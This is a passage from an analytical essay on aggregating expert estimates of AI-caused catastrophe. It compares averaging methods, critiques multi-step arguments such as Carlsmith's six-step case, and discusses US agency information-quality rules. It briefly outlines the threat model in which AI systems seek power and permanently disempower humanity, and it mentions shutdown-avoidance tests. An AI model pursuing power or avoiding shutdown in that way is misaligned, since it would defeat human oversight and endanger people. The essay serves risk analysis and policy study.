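The median is 3 percent, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, 1 and 5 percent. The answers add up to 161.71, so the arithmetic mean is 16.2 percent, which happens to equal the mean of the real 2023 survey. The natural logarithms of the odds average −3.88, so the geometric mean of the odds is 0.0206, which corresponds to a probability of 2.0 percent.

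All three could serve as a central estimate, and the largest is eight times the smallest. The table shows how each one changes when a single expert revises her probability.

| Change | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 16.2% | 2.0% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.01% to 0.000001% | 3% | 16.2% | 0.8% |
| One of the 5% answers falls to 1% | 1% | 15.8% | 1.7% |
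| Highest answer rises from 90% to 99% | 3% | 17.1% | 2.6% |

The second row lowers a probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million. Few people could say what evidence would support one of these over the other, and in practice both mean "it won't happen". Yet the change cuts the geometric mean of odds by more than half, while it lowers the arithmetic mean by only a thousandth of a percentage point.

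The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, because the two most worried experts account for 87 percent of it. If the other eight all divided their answers by ten, the mean would still be at least 14 percent. The median would fall by two thirds if one expert near the middle changed their answer from 5 percent to 1 percent.

### The same formulas on real answers

The answers to the general question in the 2023 survey have a median and a mean but no geometric mean of odds, because some researchers answered zero percent and others 100 percent. Those answers correspond to odds of zero and infinity, whose product is undefined.

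An analyst could replace those answers with numbers slightly above zero and slightly below 100, but the result would depend on the numbers chosen. By Kauk's figures, about 5 percent or more of the answers were zero. If exactly 5 percent were, each tenfold cut in the replacement value would lower the pooled odds by 11 percent. Replacing zero with one in a billion instead of one in a thousand would halve the odds, though the researchers who answered "0" probably meant neither number.

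The 2024 collaboration allows a rough comparison of two ways to average estimates. If each group's median is treated as one expert's estimate and given equal weight, the arithmetic mean of 20 percent and the sceptics' 0.12 percent is 10.1 percent, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7 percent. If the sceptics had said 0.012 percent, the arithmetic mean would still be about 10 percent, but the geometric mean of odds would give 0.5 percent.

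Analysts of these surveys have not agreed on a formula either. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of when researchers expect human-level AI, the analyst was "quite uncertain" how best to combine the individual forecasts. He considered the arithmetic mean, which earlier papers had used, a reasonable option, but chose the median because it gives the same answer whether one combines the probabilities for a given year or the years for a given probability. That property is mathematically convenient, but it does not help determine which figure to use in a decision.

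A panel whose members agree does not necessarily give a better estimate. When Kauk asked 241 AI language models the general question in November 2026, the median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The researchers' answers varied far more, but Kauk thinks the models' answers probably repeat what people have written, including the published surveys. Adding the models' answers to those of the 1,321 researchers would narrow the distribution without adding evidence. Keith's warning about counting heads applies especially to the models.

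### Froolow's argument

Some estimates come from an argument in several steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the danger into six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that make plans and pursue goals.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive.
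4. Some of the unsafe ones seek power in highly damaging ways.
5. This continues until humanity has permanently lost its power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

He gave these claims probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Multiplied together, they come to about 5 percent.

Froolow's *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022) objects that single figures for the steps leave out how unsure people are about each one. Froolow instead drew a value for each of the six steps at random from the spread of different people's estimates, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. Most runs gave a low risk and a few gave a very high one. Froolow's headline estimate was about 1.6 percent, and Froolow argued that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent.

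In an invented example, each of six steps has a probability of either 95 percent or 25 percent, and we consider the two equally likely. The average for each step is 60 percent, and multiplying the six averages gives an average risk of 4.7 percent. The median risk is 1.3 percent, and 42 of the 64 possible combinations, those with at least three low values, give that risk or less. The risk is 74 percent in the one combination where all six values are high. The seven combinations with no more than one low value supply more than 60 percent of the average.

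So the typical risk is 1.3 percent and the average risk is 4.7 percent. The uncertainty about the steps did not lower the average. When the steps' values are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, however wide the spread. The uncertainty lowered the median instead, for the same reason that a lognormal distribution's median lies below its mean.

Critics replied that decisions should be based on the average. If someone thinks there is a one in 64 chance that the risk is 74 percent, her probability of catastrophe should include that possibility, even though she probably lives in one of the safer worlds. This seems to me the decisive objection to treating 1.6 percent as *the* risk.

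Froolow's argument goes wrong by applying a method from astronomy to a different kind of question. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, asked why nobody has found signs of other civilizations. It showed that the average number of civilizations in the galaxy can be large even if there is a substantial chance that humanity is alone, so the average can't settle whether other civilizations exist. The question about AI is whether a single event will happen, and the probability of that event is the average of its probabilities under all the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is.

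Another objection is that the probabilities of the steps may not be independent. Someone who thinks that safe AI is very hard to build may also expect unsafe systems to seek power and to succeed. In the invented example, suppose that the six values always move together, so that all are 95 percent or all are 25 percent. The average risk is then 37 percent instead of 4.7 percent, even though the possible values for each step are the same. The 2025 survey found two groups of experts, one confident that AI can be controlled and one doubtful, which suggests that some of this dependence is real.

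Multiplying the probabilities of many steps also tends to produce low estimates, because people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100 percent. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. It affects Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent as well as Froolow's estimate of 1.6 percent.

Froolow's distribution is still useful for planning research because, unlike a single figure of 5 percent, it can show whether most of the expected harm comes from a few combinations. If it does, finding out whether those combinations are real is worth a lot of money. A study showing that one step is unlikely could remove most of the estimated risk, while a study showing that the step is likely could justify much stronger precautions.

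### Expected loss and divided opinion

For the invented panel of ten, the choice of average changes the estimate of expected deaths. Suppose each expert is equally likely to be right and the catastrophe would kill 800 million people. The expected number of deaths is then the arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities times 800 million, or about 129 million. Using the median instead gives 24 million, and the geometric mean of odds gives 16 million. A measure that cut every expert's probability by a tenth would save about 13 million lives on average, but an analyst who used the median would estimate 2.4 million.

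This mean depends on weighting the experts equally. If the expert who answered 90 percent deserves a weight of 1 percent instead of 10, and the others share the rest equally, the mean falls to 8.8 percent. The means of real surveys also depend on how high answers are weighted. In 2023, about one researcher in twenty answered 70 percent or more, and those answers account for at least 3.5 of the mean's 16.2 points. Some of these researchers may have thought carefully about the question, while others may have spent only a few seconds on it because the questionnaire was long.

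It also assumes that every expert has the same loss in mind. The researcher surveys combine extinction with disempowerment, which might kill few people or many. Multiplying their mean of 18.3 percent by the world's population would therefore not give the expected number of deaths. The 2026 panel used a definition better suited to this calculation, but its published summary has only medians.

A median is most misleading when opinion is split into two camps. Suppose six experts put the risk at 0.1 percent and four put it at 40 percent. The median is 0.1 percent, and a reader who saw only that figure would not suspect that anyone was worried. If one of the six changes their estimate to 40 percent, the median rises to about 20 percent, a probability that nobody on the panel believes. If a second does the same, the median rises to 40 percent, 400 times its original value, while the mean has gone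 from 16 percent to 24.

The 2024 collaboration was a real panel of this kind. A combined median for its 22 participants would have depended mostly on how many people the institute recruited from each side. Reporting the estimates separately, 20 percent for the concerned group and 0.12 percent for the other, avoids this problem and lets a decision maker calculate a break-even weight for the concerned group. Suppose she would pay for a precaution if the risk were at least 1 percent. With weight *w* on the concerned group, the average risk is 0.12 + 19.88*w* percent, which reaches 1 percent when *w* is about 0.044, so she should pay if she thinks the concerned group has more than about a 4 percent chance of being right.

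## Whether a probability of AI catastrophe could meet the guidelines

A research institute can publish both 20 percent and 0.12 percent and let readers choose, but a federal agency would have to check either figure against its information quality guidelines, including its version of the SDWA principles, before publishing it as its own.

### Would the guidelines apply?

OMB's definition of information excludes opinions, as long as the agency makes clear that it is offering "someone's opinion rather than fact or the agency's views". Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI disaster at only 15 percent. She was describing her own view, so the guidelines would not have covered the figure even though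 she ran an agency.

An agency can't use this exclusion for a number that it relies on. The guidelines apply if it releases an outsider's work in a way that reasonably suggests it agrees. They also apply if the agency tells a contractor to publish something or has the authority to approve it before release. They don't cover a researcher who has a federal grant but decides what to publish, though OMB suggests that she add a disclaimer. They also don't cover press releases or links to other people's web pages.

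A figure can also come under the guidelines years after its publication. In a hypothetical example from OMB, nobody considers five studies influential when they appear, but two years later an agency bases a major regulation on them and must check them against the stricter standards before it proposes the rule. Similarly, AI Impacts is a private project, so the guidelines don't bind it when it publishes its surveys of AI researchers. But they would apply to an agency that cited the surveys' median to justify licensing AI developers, because the agency would be disseminating that figure.

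The adopt-or-adapt paragraph covers only risks to health, safety and the environment. An event that kills a tenth of humanity clearly qualifies. Permanent disempowerment, which the surveys of researchers combine with extinction, might not qualify if few people died.

### What Homeland Security published

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress came close to asking for a probability of AI catastrophe. It told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of six threats, including AI, over the next 30 years. The assessment had to estimate how likely each threat was where this was "reasonably feasible and credible". RAND, a research organization that runs a research center for the department, did the work. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, summarized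 the likelihoods roughly as follows. (This Narayanan is not the co-author of the essay on AI probabilities.)

| Threat | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 kilometers across | Once in about 10 million years |
| Volcanic supereruption | Once in about 15,000 years |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates from "negligible" to more than 80% |
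| Catastrophe enabled by AI | "Deeply uncertain" |

Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe and little rigorous modeling. They expected structured expert elicitation to fall short for risks this new, and said they would have low confidence in a probability from any source. That is a coherent reason to leave the number out, but they applied it inconsistently. They also considered the true probability of nuclear war unknowable, yet their summary gives the range of other people's estimates, which it could also have done for AI.

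They gave no numbers but still made estimates. They judged AI about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans are, and added that this "seems high as it is". In one table they list the risk from AI as increasing over the next decade, but in the summary they say uncertainty makes any change difficult to determine. Readers can't tell what probability "high" means, which is Morgan's objection to expressing uncertainty only in words.

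The assessment carries a disclaimer that its results do not necessarily reflect the department's official views. The guidelines probably still cover it, because the department commissioned it to meet a duty from Congress. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, described the department itself as the publisher (AEI 2024). If the department directed the release or could approve it, then the department sponsored the assessment, as OMB defines the term.

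Homeland Security also described the risk in words in a June 2024 report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The department warned that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). These documents do not rule out that a federal agency has published a probability of AI catastrophe. If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published such a probability as its own finding, the guidelines would apply whether the figure came from its tests or from a survey.

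### Are the surveys the best available science?

A survey is an accepted way to find out what people think. The 2023 survey of AI researchers appeared in a journal, and OMB generally presumes that peer-reviewed results are objective unless someone makes a persuasive case against them. A survey also passes OMB's reproducibility test easily, since anyone with the responses can recalculate the median. But recalculating it only confirms what the researchers answered and does not show that their answers are good evidence about AI catastrophe.

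Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are not reliable. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in three ways. One is to use past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers' accidents. This works less well as the cases become less similar. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but these are weak evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

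Another way is to reason from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory of how technology and government will develop.

That leaves personal judgment, supported by the forecaster's record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a record can reveal whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first reports it, while the second does the same but never goes below 1 percent. They calculate that, with a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better.

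This number is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which are about rare events. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, or a little over a thousand if every event had a true probability below 1 percent. Larger exaggerations can be detected with fewer questions. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, whereas if 1 percent were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5 percent. Exaggeration can therefore be detected from a forecaster's record if it includes enough rare events. But there aren't hundreds of events comparable to an AI catastrophe, and skill at forecasting elections may not carry over, so the objection about missing precedents still stands.

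They also argue that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. But they note in a footnote that the rule rewards her for reporting the mean of her range. They think the median may be closer to what people mean by a true belief, although an agency needs the mean for benefit-cost analysis.

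The surveys can still be the "best available" evidence if nothing better exists, but the reliability of the method and the nature of the decision must also justify using them. A survey with a 10 percent response rate might justify paying for research or making companies report accidents, but it would be weak support for a rule that stopped companies from training new models.

### What is practicable, and which bounds are appropriate?

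The more sensible reading of "practicable" is that the agency must be able to defend its central estimate. If calculating one were enough, a central estimate would always be practicable, because anyone can calculate a median in a few minutes. Congress made this explicit in the 2022 law when it asked for likelihoods that were "credible" as well as feasible. The Safe Drinking Water Act doesn't include the word "credible", and the D.C. Circuit avoided deciding what an agency must do when it has no good central estimate. An agency that omitted the estimate would have a reasonable argument for doing so, but it should explain what it tried and why the result was too weak to publish.

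Upper and lower bounds are harder to give. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' answers on extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. These two figures would make poor bounds, since a quarter of the experts gave answers of 12 percent or more. They also measure only how much the experts differ, so if the experts all share a mistake, the true risk could be well outside the range.

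The word "appropriate" lets an agency publish such figures as a range of opinion, or publish no bounds at all. Treating the top of the range as a cautious estimate would be risky. In the chloroform case, the D.C. Circuit accepted that EPA might choose the protective end of a range that its evidence supported, but the evidence on AI rules out so little that an agency could use the same reasoning to defend almost any figure.

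### The case for a pooled figure

Any decision about an expensive rule relies on some view of the risk. If an agency publishes a pooled figure with its range and formula, other people can check that view. Otherwise officials may rely on private figures that nobody else sees. People can also read the same figure very differently. Khan thought 15 percent was optimistic, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought a figure would have to be about a thousand times lower to count as optimistic. A benefit-cost analysis doesn't depend on whether anyone calls the figure optimistic.

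The best reply is that, with losses this large, small differences in a poorly supported number can decide the result. Suppose a precaution would remove a hundredth of the risk of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people. The precaution saves 80,000 lives on average if the risk is 1 percent, but only 800 if the risk is 0.01 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that even a 1 percent figure would lead governments to consider drastic measures such as stopping AI development, although no method supports the figure.

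An agency would need the risk without a new rule as its baseline, but that risk may also be hard to define, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the essay. An analyst can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody does anything. AI has no such clear baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

A pooled mean therefore makes sense as one input to a benefit-cost analysis, where the agency can vary the weights and show how the results change. It is much less suitable as a headline figure.

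### Separate figures and no center

An agency could instead publish each group's figure for AI separately, as EPA did with its twelve experts on fine particles. This would avoid a central estimate that depends on whom the agency recruited, and policy makers could use Keith's test to see whether the disagreement matters.

Forecasters disagree within groups as well as between them. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Within the middle half of the AI experts, the highest answer was 48 times the lowest. An agency that published only the two medians would omit this larger disagreement, so it would need to publish the spread within each group or, better, every answer.

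Readers would also have to decide which group to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor would give more weight to the superforecasters, because subject experts have done worse than trained forecasters in past research. Someone who thinks the danger depends on technical facts about AI might choose the experts. Separate figures also fit the statute imperfectly. The statute requires a central estimate "for the specific populations", meaning the people at risk, and both groups' estimates describe the same population. An agency could comply by calling them alternative central estimates, but it would have to say that it was not choosing between them.

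### The case for no number

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose publishing a number partly because they think governments owe citizens reasons they can examine. If a government bans the open release of AI models, the people who lose by the ban deserve such reasons, and a forecaster's guess isn't one, even when stated as a percentage. They think governments should ignore simple averages of researchers' answers and choose policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. They would accept forecasts that come with a clear account of the process and evidence behind them.

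Another reader replied that Narayanan and Kapoor also have no past cases or tested theory to support their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. The reader added that if nobody knows the risk, it is just as important to ask whether a policy would be adequate if the risk were high.

Their partial answer is that people who want to restrict others' freedom should carry the burden of proof. For the same reason, they examine why forecasters might exaggerate the risk and say little about why forecasters might understate it. Placing the burden of proof this way is a defensible political principle, but it concerns how a government should use an estimate. The National Research Council advised EPA to look for errors in both directions when making one.

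### Narrower risks with better evidence

An agency could instead estimate particular harms for which it has measurements. Researchers took this approach in the quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that appeared in 2025 and 2026. An analyst divides an attack into steps, estimates the chance of success at each, and compares attackers with and without AI.

As an invented example, suppose criminal groups make 200 attempts a year to shut down hospitals' computers. They get into the network in 20 percent of attempts, spread through it unnoticed in 30 percent of those, and cause a shutdown in 25 percent of the cases where they spread. The success rate is then 1.5 percent, or three shutdowns a year. If each shutdown costs $40 million, the expected loss is $120 million a year. Now suppose tests show that AI raises the rate of getting in to 40 percent and the rate of spreading unnoticed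 to 45 percent. The success rate becomes 4.5 percent and the expected loss $360 million, so AI adds $240 million a year to the expected loss.

An analyst who is unsure of these inputs can run a simulation, as EPA did for PFAS. The agency could report the mean and percentiles as the second and third disclosure items. It could also compare the forecast with the following year's attacks. The model's weakest inputs would probably be the number of attempts, which may rise when attacks become easier, and how much hospitals use AI to defend themselves.

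Willis and colleagues also favor tracing the steps that lead to a disaster, because this shows which steps people understand. They describe an experiment in which researchers used an AI model for drug discovery to design toxic molecules. One of the researchers said that making the molecules would be another barrier. Testing the design step alone would therefore exaggerate the danger, which a risk model that includes both steps can avoid.

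With narrow estimates, an agency may measure what is easy to measure and overlook what matters most. Willis and colleagues compare this to looking only under a lamppost. A model of hospital attacks is almost no use for estimating whether AI could kill 800 million people. Extrapolating from small impacts to large ones works for asteroids because the same physical process causes both. Nobody knows whether a loss of control over AI would resemble a larger cyberattack, so even an excellent record of small incidents may be a poor guide to that risk. Narrow estimates are a good basis for rules against the harms they cover, but adding them together doesn't produce a probability of AI catastrophe.

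### When a missing figure looks like zero

If an agency publishes no number, readers may conclude that the risk is negligible. This is most likely in a table where other hazards have numbers, or in a benefit-cost analysis, where a benefit without a figure adds nothing to the total. Willis and colleagues warn against this conclusion in a footnote that begins, "Low confidence is not a proxy for low probability." It would be safer to put that sentence next to the blank entry.

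For a benefit-cost analysis, an agency can publish the probability of catastrophe at which a rule would break even. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people. If the agency values each life at $10 million, the loss would be $8 quadrillion, and the rule would break even at a risk of about 1 in 80,000. Even the skeptics in the 2024 collaboration gave a median about a hundred times higher, though they defined the outcome differently.

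This calculation makes the rule look better supported than it is. The agency has no more evidence that the rule would remove a tenth of the risk than it has about the risk itself. If the rule removed only a hundred-thousandth of the risk, the break-even risk would be 12.5 percent. The assumed loss is also around seventy times the world's annual output, so it can't represent what people could pay to avoid the catastrophe. An agency should therefore show the break-even probability under several assumptions about the rule's effect and the value of the loss. This would at least make it difficult to mistake the lack of a probability estimate for a probability of zero.

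### A model disclosure

The draft below shows what an agency could publish to support a rule on advanced AI, using existing surveys and the five items in the 1996 Act. It uses the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of "AI catastrophe", which is AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

1. **Population.** The estimates cover everyone in the world, or about 8 billion people. They do not distinguish between countries or age groups.
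2. **Expected risk or central estimate.** The agency has no expected risk to report. On a 2026 panel, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put it at about 2 percent and the median AI expert at 12 percent.
3. **Upper and lower bounds.** The agency can't give bounds with a stated level of confidence. For extinction alone, the middle half of the AI experts in 2022 gave answers from 0.25 to 12 percent, and three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less. These figures show the spread of opinion.
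4. **Significant uncertainties.** Nobody knows how fast AI will advance, whether developers can control much more capable systems, or how governments will respond. It is also unclear whether experts can judge such questions reliably. Tests of whether AI systems can avoid being shut down would help, as would records of accidents and forecasts of nearer events that people can check.
5. **Studies for and against.** A peer-reviewed survey of AI researchers in 2023 found a median of 5 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all such estimates are too unreliable for policy. The agency has not combined the estimates, because they concern different outcomes and come from different groups.

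An agency can meet the first and fourth items in full. It can also meet most of the fifth, but it has no method for resolving the inconsistencies and can only explain them. The Act only requires it to list peer-reviewed studies, so it could legally leave out the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. The Labor Department's version for health risks also covers unreviewed studies, so leaving the essay out would be harder to justify under that version.

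The draft only partly meets the second item, because the medians are central estimates of what the respondents believe, and the two from 2026 each depend on a scenario whose probability the agency doesn't have. The draft does not meet the third item in the sense used for drinking water, where an upper bound has a stated relationship to data.

An agency could improve the second item by commissioning its own expert elicitation. It would ask every expert how likely the same outcome is by the same deadline, with and without the proposed rule. It could then publish each answer and the two means, and use the difference between the means to estimate the rule's benefit. Adding experts would not solve the problem with the third item, because an agency can't learn from a panel how far the whole panel might be wrong.
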